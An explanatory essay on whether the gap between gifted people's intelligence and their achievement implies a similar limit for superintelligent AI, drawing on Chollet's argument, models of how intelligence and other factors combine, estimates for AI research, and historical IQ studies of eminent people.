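# What human achievement needs besides intelligence, and whether AI would have it

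## The inference from gifted people to AI

Psychologists have studied how intelligence relates to achievement for more than a century, and in the past decade writers have cited their findings in a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Very intelligent people tend to do better than others at school and at work, but they rarely achieve in proportion to their intelligence. Some writers infer that a very intelligent AI would also achieve less than its intelligence suggests. Others reply that people need much besides intelligence, such as health, persistence and useful acquaintances, and that an AI might have these things or do without them. Whether the inference holds depends on what kept gifted people from achieving more, and on whether the same things would constrain an AI.

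Intelligence here means the ability to reason, learn and solve unfamiliar problems. Some people define it more broadly, as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) objects in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that by this definition Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. The broad definition also counts success as part of intelligence, so it leaves no way to ask what else success requires.

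IQ tests measure the narrower ability in people. An IQ score shows how a person ranks against others. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) at 15, so about one person in 44 scores above 130 and one or two in a million score above 170. Someone who scores 170 is not 1.3 times as intelligent as someone who scores 130, so the phrase "in proportion to their intelligence" is loose but usable.

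Achievement is what a person gets done that other people value. Eminence is lasting recognition for achievement, and researchers usually measure it by citations, prizes, rank or space in reference works. A non-cognitive complement is anything other than intelligence that achievement depends on. It can be a trait, such as diligence, or a circumstance, such as growing up near a good school.

### Chollet's argument

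The best-known version of the inference comes from François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras and was working at Google when he published *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* in 2017. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that comes from AI systems improving AI systems. In the most popular scenario, according to Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, super-intelligent algorithms create ever higher intelligences, which is a different thing from the same intelligence merely running faster. Critics have attacked the idea from several sides. The survey of critiques in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) includes doubts about accelerating growth and also doubts about what intelligence would gain in practice. Chollet raised both. The part of his essay that concerns gifted people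 has three steps:

1. If brainpower decided what one can do, people with extreme IQs would have extreme achievements.
2. They do not.
3. So a superhuman brain would not give an AI extreme achievements either.

On the first step, Chollet writes that such people would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and take over the world, as some people fear AI will do. He offers evidence for the second step in a passage that appears in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018). He grants that IQ correlates with socioeconomic success, and that a person with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to do well than a person with an IQ of 70. But he thinks the correlation breaks down above some point, and he knows of no evidence that a person at 170 is more likely to make a great impact than a person at 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported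 a score of 126, and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, reported 124, the same level as "legions of mediocre scientists". Chollet estimates that roughly 50,000 living people have IQs of 170 or more (the standard scale implies closer to 12,000), and he asks how many of them will solve a problem a tenth as significant as Watson's.

Francois Chollet concludes that "exceptional intelligence does not, on its own, confer you with proportionally exceptional power", in a passage Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet thinks an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably develop no greater capabilities than a smart contemporary human.

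Chollet also explains the human record by arguing that the brain is not the bottleneck. A bottleneck is the scarcest necessary factor, which limits the result however plentiful the others are. In a 2019 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, he said that many very smart people today are like Einstein when he was a patent clerk. In his view, Einstein achieved what he did because a genius met a big problem at the right time, which might never have happened. Chollet argued that when one part of a system with several necessary factors improves, another part becomes the new bottleneck.

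Other writers have repeated the argument or made similar ones. In Mind Matters' *The “superintelligent AI myth”* (2018), Brendan Dixon, a software architect, argued that a lack of intelligence hurts people below an IQ of about 70, but that more of it adds little above about 130. Patel writes that "The physicists are not running the world," and suspects that extreme power correlates even less with abstract reasoning than with height. He argues that power comes from the authority and trust that make large numbers of people cooperate. He still expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, but thinks it a mistake to picture a single AI outwitting the world.

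### Whether the observation holds

In *Quickies*, a December 2017 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered the claim about stratospheric intelligence by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. He found some valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay but nothing close to a proof of impossibility, and he thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as the near-certainty of enthusiasts such as Ray Kurzweil.

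The three names refute the claim that no extremely intelligent person ever achieved anything extreme, but Chollet needs only his weaker claim that such people seldom do, which the names don't refute. Using them as evidence also involves some circularity. Newton died long before anyone devised an intelligence test, and people call him a genius largely because of what he achieved.

Chollet's examples have a worse problem, which is that they don't account for how rare very high IQs are. On the standard scale, people with IQs between 120 and 140 outnumber people above 170 by more than fifty thousand to one. Even if someone above 170 were a thousand times more likely to become a great scientist, great scientists from the lower band would still outnumber those from the higher by more than fifty to one. So one would expect to find many famous scientists who scored in the 120s and 130s whether or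 not intelligence above 130 helps. It is more useful to compare the share of people at each IQ level who achieve something notable.

A similar caution applies to powerful people. A reader commenting on Patel's essay asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If winning office takes charisma, a desire for power and a tolerance for risk as well as intelligence, the winners will seldom be the most intelligent people alive, but intelligence may still matter a lot.

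### The narrow range of human minds

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit now concerned with the risks of advanced AI, repeated Aaronson's three names and then raised an objection he thought more important. Even if the most gifted people achieve less than one might expect, he argued, people differ very little from one another compared with the range of minds that could exist. Einstein did not have a brain 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster.

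Yudkowsky also gives a genetic reason why Einstein could not have had much mental machinery that other people lack. If an adaptation needs ten parts, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand has all ten (one half multiplied by itself ten times). That is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. Complex machinery in a sexually reproducing species is therefore nearly universal, and individuals differ in how it is tuned. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* uses the same fact to explain much of why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

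From this Yudkowsky concludes that the limits of human ability don't limit what other minds can do. If they did, the cleverest chimpanzees' inability to build rockets would have shown that no human could reach the Moon. His other counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself and far surpassed human players in three days. No person could have reinvented centuries of Go strategy alone and then beaten the masters. Inferring the limits of minds from the limits of people fails for Go, so anyone who applies the same inference to general intelligence has to explain why it would work there.

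He also argues that observing von Neumann gives us almost no evidence about whether a brain 100 times the size of von Neumann's, thinking a million times faster, could accomplish enormous things. In a world where it could, the actual von Neumann would look no more impressive than he did in ours.

Brain size shows how variation within a species can differ from variation between species. Among people, brain volume accounts for only about 6% of the differences in IQ, according to *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*. Yet humans have about 86 billion neurons and chimpanzees an estimated 28 billion, as *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* reports. The two species differ in other ways too, but a researcher who had measured only people might well have concluded that brain size hardly matters.

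### Explaining differences and having effects

That mistake is easy to make because most of the human evidence is reported as variance explained, which is the share of the differences between people in an outcome that goes with differences in one factor. It equals the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5, in an example from *Meaningful Associations Redux*, corresponds to 25%. The statistic describes a population. *From observational to dynamic genetics* explains that although genes are estimated to account for 80% of the variation in height, this does not mean that 80% of any one person's height comes from genes.

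A factor can be necessary for a trait and still explain almost none of the variation in it. *Genes, Heritability, ‘Race’, and Intelligence* gives the example of how many fingers people have. Genes build hands with five fingers, but much of the variation in number comes from accidents with machinery. Nearly everyone has the genes for five fingers, so those genes explain few of the differences between people.

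A factor can also explain little of the difference between people at any one time, yet have a large effect when it rises for everybody. Jelenkovic, Hur and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic and environmental influences on adult human height across birth cohorts*, pooled data on twins born between 1886 and 1994. Among European men, genes explained between 69% and 87% of the differences in height within each birth group, which left at most about 31% for everything else, including living conditions. Yet average height rose from 171.5 cm in the earliest group to 180.7 cm among men born in the 1970s, an increase of about one and a half standard deviations. Some of that increase may reflect a changing mix of national registers, but the researchers think better living standards probably explain the general rise.

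The same arithmetic applies to intelligence. Suppose IQ correlates at 0.3 with some measure of achievement, and so explains 9% of the variance in it. Each additional standard deviation of IQ then predicts 0.3 standard deviations more achievement. If intelligence causes the achievement and the relationship stays linear far beyond the human range, a mind 20 standard deviations above average in IQ would be 6 above average in achievement, a level that about one person in a billion reaches. Nobody can learn from human data whether the relationship stays linear that far. Chollet believes it flattens near an IQ of 130.

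Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when everyone studied has similar scores on a factor. It makes flattening hard to detect. If IQ correlates at 0.5 with success in the whole population, and a profession admits people whose scores spread half as widely, the correlation inside the profession drops to about 0.28. IQ then explains about 8% of the variance in success, down from 25%, even though each extra point adds as much to success as before. A weak correlation among scientists is therefore compatible with either a steady benefit from intelligence or a plateau.

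Chollet has since given another reason to expect a plateau, which would weaken Yudkowsky's objection. In a later post, he describes intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into models that work in new situations, and says this efficiency has an upper bound. He compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" and says the human ball is already fairly round. If he is right, the space of possible minds may be vast but contain few that learn much more efficiently than people do. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes the post and disputes it.

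Towell answers that efficiency is always relative to some range of problems, and that evolution tuned people for problems they could handle while keeping about seven things in mind. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, takes account of thousands of interacting parts at once. Chollet responds to the memory advantage of machines by pointing out that people have notebooks and databases. Towell replies that a notebook can hold 500 variables but does not let anyone consider them together. This seems right for some problems, though no one knows how many. A ceiling on learning efficiency would not limit how fast AI systems work or how many work at once.

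### Missing complements

Chollet's account of Einstein suggests a different reply. If a genius also needs the right problem at the right time, then the many clever people who achieved little may have lacked the problem, the health to pursue it, or a patron. Their lives show what intelligence accomplishes when something else is missing. An AI might not lack the same things, since its operators can choose its problem and it does not tire.

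Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, made an early version of this reply in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone is typically not what allowed individuals to change history, and cited William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. But humanity as a whole has made considerable progress, and Barak argued that a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and ran faster than the real one. This argument doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so it would hold even if Chollet were right that human intelligence is already close to its upper limit.

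Chollet's thought experiment excludes this possibility by putting the superhuman brain in a human body, which has one life and can be in only one place at a time. An AI running in a data centre would have different limits, and the experience of gifted people is a poor guide to them.

The reply undercuts the inference without proving the opposite. Two explanations fit the observation that people with very high IQs seldom achieve in proportion to them. Intelligence may stop helping beyond a certain point, in which case very intelligent AI should fall short in the same way. Or it may go on helping while other necessary things are scarce, in which case the observation is not evidence about a system that has plenty of them. To undercut Chollet's inference, one only needs to show that the second explanation is a serious possibility. Showing that AI would achieve a great deal would mean establishing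 that AI systems have those other things, and that nothing else would hold them back, such as slow experiments or a lack of the authority and trust that Patel thinks power depends on. Yudkowsky limits his own reply in the same way. He set out to test whether Chollet's arguments were valid, and said that an invalid argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument.

Much also depends on how intelligence and its complements combine, because an AI that lacks only one of them may be nearly as capable as an AI that has them all, or nearly useless.

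## How intelligence and other factors might combine

Three simple formulas describe how an outcome can depend on several factors at once. In each, Y is achievement, and x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ are the amounts a person has of intelligence, effort, health and whatever else achievement requires. The units are arbitrary, so we can set them so that a typical person has 1 of each.

An additive model sums the factors, each multiplied by a weight:

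Y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

If the weights add up to 1, a typical person achieves 1. Strength in one factor makes up for weakness in another, as a good exam can make up for poor coursework. An extra unit of intelligence adds as much to the achievement of a lazy person as to that of a diligent one. If achievement were additive in this way, it would weaken the reply to Chollet that gifted people lacked other things. Those shortages would not reduce what intelligence contributed, so gifted people's record would already show everything that intelligence can add.

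A multiplicative model takes the product:

Y = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

If the factors multiply, a 10% increase in any one of them raises achievement by 10%, so the absolute gain is larger for someone who has more of the others. A value near zero in one factor keeps achievement low even when the others are high.

In a bottleneck model, achievement equals the scarcest factor:

Y = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

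A factory with wheels for 100 cars and engines for 30 can build 30 cars, and more wheels won't help. In *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development*, Jones (2007) uses a milder version of this idea to explain why income per person in the richest countries is more than 50 times that in the poorest. If firms need all their inputs together, a problem anywhere in the production chain can cut output sharply.

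### One formula that contains all three

Economists have a single function that covers these cases and everything in between. According to Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it in 1961. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution, and the function is:

Y = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

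The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of machines, and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, then σ is 2.

When σ is very large, ρ approaches 1 and the function becomes the weighted sum. When σ approaches 1, ρ approaches 0 and the function becomes a product in which each factor has its weight as an exponent. When σ approaches 0, ρ approaches minus infinity. Raising a small number to a large negative power gives a very large number, so the term for the scarcest factor becomes much larger than the others and the function becomes the bottleneck model.

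With five equally weighted factors, the middle case gives the fifth root of their product rather than the product itself. Doubling all five factors doubles the fifth root but multiplies the product by 32. Some of the huge differences that multiplicative models produce therefore come from this compounding, and would not appear in a model with the same elasticity but no compounding.

Enough of one input can make up for having almost none of another if the elasticity is above 1. When it is below 1, increasing one input alone can raise output only up to a limit. For example, with two equally weighted inputs and an elasticity of 0.61, an unlimited supply of one input raises output only about threefold if the other stays the same.

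### Why a few researchers produce so much

The multiplicative model became attractive partly because research output is so unequal. William Shockley, a physicist who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the transistor, studied publication rates at large laboratories in 1957. Zener (1968) returned to Shockley's data in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*. At Los Alamos, 161 men had published 258 papers. More than a third had published nothing in four years, and a very small group had written a large share of the papers.

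Differences like these are hard to explain if research talent is a single trait with a bell-shaped distribution, like height, and output is proportional to it. The most prolific people would have to be many standard deviations above average. According to the web page *Leaky Pipelines*, Shockley solved this by treating research as a series of steps. A scientist has an idea, reads the background, runs experiments, writes a paper and gets it published, and each step can use only what the previous one produced. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of eight steps will produce about 25 times as much (1.5 to the eighth power). This also implies, according to *Leaky Pipelines*, that after people have improved several steps, the remaining ones become a severe bottleneck.

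The same reasoning predicts how output is distributed across people. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. So the logarithm of output should follow a bell curve, and output itself should follow a lognormal distribution, with most people bunched at the low end and a long tail of very productive ones.

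Zener closely fitted the publication counts from Los Alamos with only three factors. He assumed that each was equally likely to take any value between zero and a maximum, so that the average person achieves an eighth of what is possible (a half times a half times a half). This implied a maximum of about 13 papers at Los Alamos. He was pleased to need three factors, because he had told students for years that success in research takes curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour. But the publication counts don't identify the factors. The number needed also depends on how widely one assumes each factor varies, because eight factors that vary a little can produce about as much inequality as three that vary a lot.

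Unequal output doesn't prove that something like fixed traits multiplied together produced it. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley sort distributions of individual output into four types and link each to a different process. They link the lognormal to what they call proportionate differentiation. A lognormal distribution can arise when people gain in proportion to what they already have, so that early success compounds.

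Den Hartigh, Van Dijk and colleagues (2016) argue in *A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance* that ability, motivation, practice and coaching affect one another over many years. A gifted child, for example, attracts good teachers, learns faster and then attracts better teachers. The researchers' simulations of this process produced lopsided results similar to the scoring record of the Dutch national football team. Of the 272 players who had scored for the team, 91 had scored once, while the top two had 40 and 41 goals. Talent and opportunity reinforce each other in this process, as they do when they are multiplied, but measuring someone's traits at one time would not be enough to predict the outcome.

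### Simonton's veto

Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, applied multiplication to talent itself. Simonton (1998), in *Defining and finding talent*, proposed a weighted multiplicative model in a commentary on whether innate talent exists. One can write it as:

Talent = C₁^w₁ × C₂^w₂ × … × Cₙ^wₙ

Each C is a component trait, and its exponent w reflects how much a field depends on that trait. A trait with an exponent of zero has no effect, because any positive number to the power of zero is 1. A score of zero on a trait with a positive exponent makes the whole product zero, however high the other scores are. For example, a composer with a superb ear and memory but no willingness to write would produce no music.

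Simonton's *Talent Development as a Multidimensional, Multiplicative, and Dynamic Process* extends the idea to explain how unevenly talent is spread and how it passes through families. A child can inherit nearly all the components that made a parent exceptional and still lack one. The model also allows the components to develop at different ages. Someone whose last component matures late will show little sign of talent before then, which would help explain late bloomers.

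If achievement is a product of several factors, a zero in any one of them makes the product zero. This is harder to find in people than to state in algebra, because psychological traits have no natural zero. The zero on an IQ scale depends on where test makers set the average, and even the least diligent person in a study has some diligence. The choice of scale also affects whether factors seem to add or multiply, since taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. Psychologists test for multiplication by checking whether ability matters more for motivated people, so their results can depend on the scale they use.

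### Kremer's O-rings

The economist Michael Kremer avoided the problem by giving his factors a definite meaning. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), he named his model after the O-ring, one of thousands of parts in the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle exploded because it launched when it was too cold for that part to work properly.

In this model a product requires n tasks. A worker's skill, q, is the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains after the worker has done one of them. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the job perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless. It could equally describe someone who always takes 5% off its value. Expected output is:

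E(Y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

Here k is capital, α determines how much capital matters, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone performs perfectly. If a product takes 100 tasks and every worker has a q of 0.99, the product keeps on average about 37% of its value. With a q of 0.95, it keeps about 0.6%. The first group of workers is only about 4% more skilled than the second but produces about 62 times as much.

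Because q cannot exceed 1, excellent work on one task can do little to make up for poor work on another. If 99 workers do their tasks perfectly and the last one loses half the value, the firm gets only half. In Simonton's version, an extraordinary ear might compensate for mediocre diligence, but in Kremer's, good engineering elsewhere cannot compensate for a failed seal.

Kremer also assumed that quantity cannot substitute for quality within a single chain of production. Two mediocre chefs or quarterbacks cannot replace one good one. A firm can run the whole process many times, but each run will have the same flaws. The assumption is too strict where someone can easily check work and have it redone, and Kremer considered a version in which workers catch mistakes between stages. In that version, firms put their best people last, because a late mistake wastes all the work before it. Rembrandt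 did this when he let assistants prepare the canvas and painted the face and hands himself.

In his model, a skilled worker adds more to a team whose other members are also skilled, so the best firms pay the most for the best workers, and talented people end up working together. A gifted person with careless colleagues would look unremarkable, because their output also depends on the quality of their connections.

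### A worked example

Suppose achievement is the product of ability, effort, health, opportunity and connections, and that these five factors are independent. The natural logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Someone one standard deviation above the median on a factor then has about 1.65 times the median amount of it, someone two above has about 2.7 times, and someone three above has about 4.5 times. The variances of the logarithms add up, so each factor explains 20% of the variance in log achievement.

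A person three standard deviations above average in ability and typical in everything else achieves 4.5 times the median. A person with typical ability who is two standard deviations above average on each of the other four factors achieves about 55 times the median. Someone with both advantages achieves about 245 times the median. About one person in 44 is at least two standard deviations above average on any one factor, so about one in 3.7 million is that far above average on all four.

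These assumptions reproduce much of what Chollet observed. If one standard deviation of ability corresponds to one of IQ, ability three standard deviations above average is an IQ of 145. A person with that IQ and a random draw of the other factors has about one chance in 32,000 of achieving 245 times the median, compared with about one in 2.3 million for a person picked at random. High ability therefore makes extreme achievement about 70 times more likely, but almost nobody with high ability achieves that much. The people who do have an average IQ of only about 133, because being well above average in all five factors is less rare than being extraordinary in one and good in the rest. IQ matters at every level under these assumptions, but an observer might conclude from that average that it stops mattering somewhere around 130.

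The reply on behalf of AI is strongest in this case. If a company could build a system with an ability three standard deviations above the human median and add the other four factors by design, it would not have to wait for a one-in-3.7-million coincidence.

Now add a sixth factor, such as access to experiments. Every person in the example has 1 of it, so it has made no difference so far. Suppose that an AI has one hundredth of that. In the product, 245 falls to about 2.4, and an AI with superb ability and superb complements ends up a little above an ordinary person. The other two models give different answers (the additive one uses equal weights):

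| Case | Additive | Multiplicative | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical in everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ability three deviations up, the rest typical | 1.7 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Ability typical, the other four two deviations up | 2.4 | 55 | 1 |
| Ability three deviations up, the other four two up | 3.1 | 245 | 2.7 |
| The same, with a sixth factor at one hundredth | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.01 |

The missing factor hardly matters in the additive model, but in the bottleneck model it alone determines the result, and the AI achieves a hundredth of what an ordinary person does. In the multiplicative model, an AI short of experiments could get back to 245 by being a hundred times better at something else, for instance by working a hundred times faster, but in the bottleneck model only more experiments would help.

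The bottleneck model also puts almost everyone below 1, because only one person in 32 is at or above the median on all five factors. Extra ability helps only those who have less of it than of any other factor. Across a population, low ability would clearly reduce achievement but high ability would add little to it, which is the pattern Dixon claimed to see above an IQ of 130. Even a real plateau in the human data could therefore come from shortages of other factors.

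Part of the contrast between the product and the bottleneck comes from compounding. To isolate the effect of the elasticity, σ, one can put the last row's six factors, equally weighted, into the CES function without raising the result to any power. Output is then 2.6 in the additive case, about 1.2 when σ is 1, 0.14 when σ is 0.61 and 0.01 in the pure bottleneck. Lowering σ from 1 to 0.61 takes the AI from slightly above an ordinary person's level to about a seventh of it, so a modest error in the elasticity can determine whether a missing factor looks like a minor problem or a severe one.

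### What is known about the elasticity in AI research

Economists have begun to estimate this number for AI research, the field where people most often predict explosive effects from more intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats research as a large set of tasks that are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.61. He objects to the usual practice of adding up researchers as if they were interchangeable, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

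In Tadepalli's model, an AI can improve by doing a larger share of research tasks or by getting more work from each unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Neither improvement can replace the other, so the slower one eventually limits progress. If AI could do half the tasks and had unlimited computing power, his formula would allow total research capacity to rise at most about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be more than 350-fold. From data on recent progress, he estimates that the efficiency of automated work is more likely to be the constraint. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations.

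Tadepalli counts the computing power that runs the automated researchers, but not what they need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, look at experiments directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought much more research computing per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, clever people (or clever AIs) could largely make up for a shortage of computing power, perhaps by designing better experiments.

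But researchers may need experiments close in size to the leading models, and as those models grew, the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, the estimated elasticity becomes −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for a pure bottleneck.

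The two estimates are very different, and the data, only 27 observations, are too thin to choose between them. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate rests on better data, but adding the size of the leading models to the calculation changed the result, which should not have happened if that estimate described research correctly.

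### The factors that nobody lists

The reply on behalf of AI therefore depends on a model in which complements raise the value of intelligence, and on a complete list of those complements. Such a list is harder to get than it seems, because researchers find out what achievement depends on mainly by comparing people, and comparisons miss whatever everybody has, like the genes for five fingers. The sixth factor in the example would not have shown up in any study of human achievement, because everyone had the same value for it, 1.

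Nearly every scientist in Shockley's laboratories had hands, could sign for equipment, could walk down the corridor to ask a colleague what had gone wrong, and remembered the previous week. These wouldn't have helped him explain who published more, because nearly everyone had them. An AI could have all the advantages that distinguish eminent people from the rest and still lack something that all 161 men he studied at Los Alamos took for granted. Studies of people can show which of the familiar complements to intelligence mattered and roughly how much. Evidence about the complements that people share has to come from AI systems themselves.

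## Historical studies of eminent people

The oldest studies of what achievement depends on start with people who were already famous and try to work out what they were like. Psychologists call this method historiometry. Simonton, in *Abstracts 400-599*, defines it as applying quantitative methods to archival data about historic people and events to test general hypotheses about human thought, feeling and action. A researcher chooses a set of eminent people, ranks them, estimates their intelligence and character from biographies, and looks for correlations.

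Researchers can rank eminent people by how much space reference works give them. Simonton (2024), in *Creativity and Genius*, describes how Charles Murray did this for Western artists, using 11 standard works. The works agreed so well that the combined score had a reliability of 0.95, where 1 would mean no random error. Michelangelo scored 100, Raphael 73 and Rodin 24. Frédéric Auguste Bartholdi, who made the Statue of Liberty, was not among the 479 artists listed as significant.

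Reputations are also fairly stable after death. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance took 35 years to be accepted, but Simonton thinks geniuses neglected in this way are rare. A stable ranking can still measure something besides achievement. Editors of reference works may copy one another's judgments, and Simonton notes that an early and violent death can improve a political leader's reputation.

### Galton's three ingredients

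Francis Galton, an English polymath, published the first book-length study of eminent people, *Hereditary Genius*, in 1869. He collected lists of English judges, statesmen, commanders, writers, scientists, musicians and painters, and counted their eminent relatives. He called a man eminent if he ranked first among about 4,000. Galton wanted to show that families pass on exceptional ability, by which he meant more than intellect. Ability had to include zeal and the power to do "a great deal of very laborious work", and he said that neither capacity without zeal nor zeal without capacity counted. Simonton expressed a similar idea algebraically in his multiplicative model.

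Galton had no separate measures of the three ingredients, and he wrote that reputation was the only test of ability he could use. He also defined natural ability as the qualities that lead to reputation, so he thought it almost a contradiction to doubt that people who had it would generally become eminent. Zeal is necessary under this definition, so his argument is not evidence that achievement actually requires it.

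He thought circumstances mattered much less. He believed that if the eminent men of any period had been swapped with other babies at birth, a fair proportion of those who stayed healthy to fifty would still have become eminent. One of his reasons was that if poor boys faced very great obstacles, only prodigies would overcome them, yet many men who had risen from humble ranks were not prodigies. This argument works only if obstacles stop the less able more often than the able. A fever or the lack of a nearby school may stop both equally often, and then those who escape it will be no more able than those who don't.

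### Estimating the IQs of the dead

Catharine Cox, a graduate student at Stanford, tried to measure what Galton had defined. For *The early mental traits of three hundred geniuses* (Cox, 1926), she studied 301 men and women born between 1450 and 1850, taken from the top of the psychologist James McKeen Cattell's list of eminent men. Her book was the second volume in a series otherwise devoted to the gifted children Lewis Terman studied. Simonton (2020), in *Galton, Terman, Cox*, describes it as the only retrospective study in the series.

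None of Cox's subjects had taken an intelligence test, so she and other raters read accounts of their early lives and judged how far ahead of their age they had been, for instance in learning to read and write. IQ then meant mental age divided by actual age, multiplied by 100, so a four-year-old who did what a typical six-year-old does had an IQ of 150. According to *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018), Cox estimated each person's IQ for the years up to 16 and again for ages 17 to 26, and gave each estimate in a raw form and a form corrected for unreliable data. Because these figures measure precocity, a Cox IQ of 160 does not necessarily mean that someone ranked first among 30,000 people, as the same score would today.

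Cox needed the correction because sparse records make people look ordinary. If nobody wrote down what a child could do at five, raters can't give the child credit for it. Cox believed the true IQs of her group were well above her estimates.

Cox was surprised to find that the estimated IQs had only a small relationship with rank of eminence, as Kaufman and Duckworth (2015) recount in *World-class expertise*. Even that small relationship may be partly due to the records. Biographers collect childhood stories about the very famous, so fame itself can raise an IQ estimate. Simonton reanalysed Cox's data in 1976 and reports in *Select Publication Abstracts* that the correlation was an artifact of data reliability and especially of a bias in how the sample was spread over time. For example, if estimated IQ and rank both drift with date of birth, they will correlate even if neither affects the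 other.

Simonton later reached a different conclusion using data on much the same people. In *Eminence, IQ, Physical and Mental Health, and Achievement Domain*, Simonton and Anna Song (2009) added unpublished data on early health for 282 of Cox's subjects and found that eminence did rise with IQ. Because the relationship appears in one analysis but not the other, it is probably weak, and it isn't strong evidence either way.

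Simonton defends the IQ estimates because they agree with other methods. Among US presidents, they correlate at between 0.70 and 0.92 with two other measures of intellect and openness to ideas that did not use Cox's procedure. But only eight presidents were among the 301 people Cox studied, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Her raters put John Quincy Adams at 165 or more and Thomas Jefferson at 160 or less, although historians consider Jefferson a much greater president. Simonton replies that Adams was more precocious. That may be true, but Adams was also the son of a leading politician, and such a childhood is more likely to leave records.

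Range restriction is another reason not to read much into a weak correlation. All of Cox's subjects came from the top of one list, and the lowest IQ among those whom Simonton and Song studied was about 111, according to the blogger Dienekes (2009) in *Eminence, IQ, physical and mental health*. Combining fields also makes the correlation harder to interpret. Philosophers had the highest IQ estimates, while generals and admirals often fell well below 140. Simonton says that some of them would not have qualified for Mensa, which admits the top 2%, so military fame evidently did not require extreme intelligence.

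Studying hereditary monarchs partly avoids the problem, since they got their positions by birth rather than for being clever. Simonton found that rated intelligence among 342 European monarchs correlated at 0.67 with leadership and at 0.32 with eminence, which means it accounted for about 10% of the variance in eminence. He acknowledges that the raters knew whom they were rating, which could have inflated both correlations.

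### Persistence

Cox also had 100 of her subjects rated on 67 character traits. She concluded that they had stood out in youth for "persistence of motive and effort", confidence in their abilities and strength of character. She claimed that someone with high but not the highest intelligence and the greatest persistence will become more eminent than someone with the highest intelligence and somewhat less persistence. People who expect a lot from AI because it does not tire could cite Cox, so the quality of her evidence matters.

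Cox and one assistant made the ratings. Cox reports that the correlation between the two raters ranged from 0.13 to 0.83 across traits and averaged 0.53. Averaging the two ratings would give a score with a reliability of about 0.69 for a typical trait, which is usable, but only about 0.23 for the worst one. Agreement also doesn't always mean the ratings are accurate, because two people who have read the same admiring biography may agree that its subject was tireless because the biographer said so.

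A biographer who knows that someone succeeded can easily describe them as a persistent child, and might have called the same child obstinate if they had gone on to achieve nothing. Kaufman and Duckworth write that the traits predicted lifetime achievement. A high average for those traits among people who all achieved a great deal does not by itself show that, because the more persistent among them may not have achieved more.

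Simonton's remedy is to hide the subjects' identities. For a study of the 39 presidents from Washington to Reagan, one team took descriptions from biographical sources and removed all identifying details. A second team then marked which of 300 adjectives applied to each anonymous president. Raters could assess 110 of the adjectives reliably, and statistical analysis grouped these into 14 broader dimensions. Only "Intellectual Brilliance", a mixture of wide interests, inventiveness, curiosity and intelligence, correlated with 846 experts' ratings of the presidents' performance. The correlation was 0.56, while Achievement Drive showed no association with the ratings.

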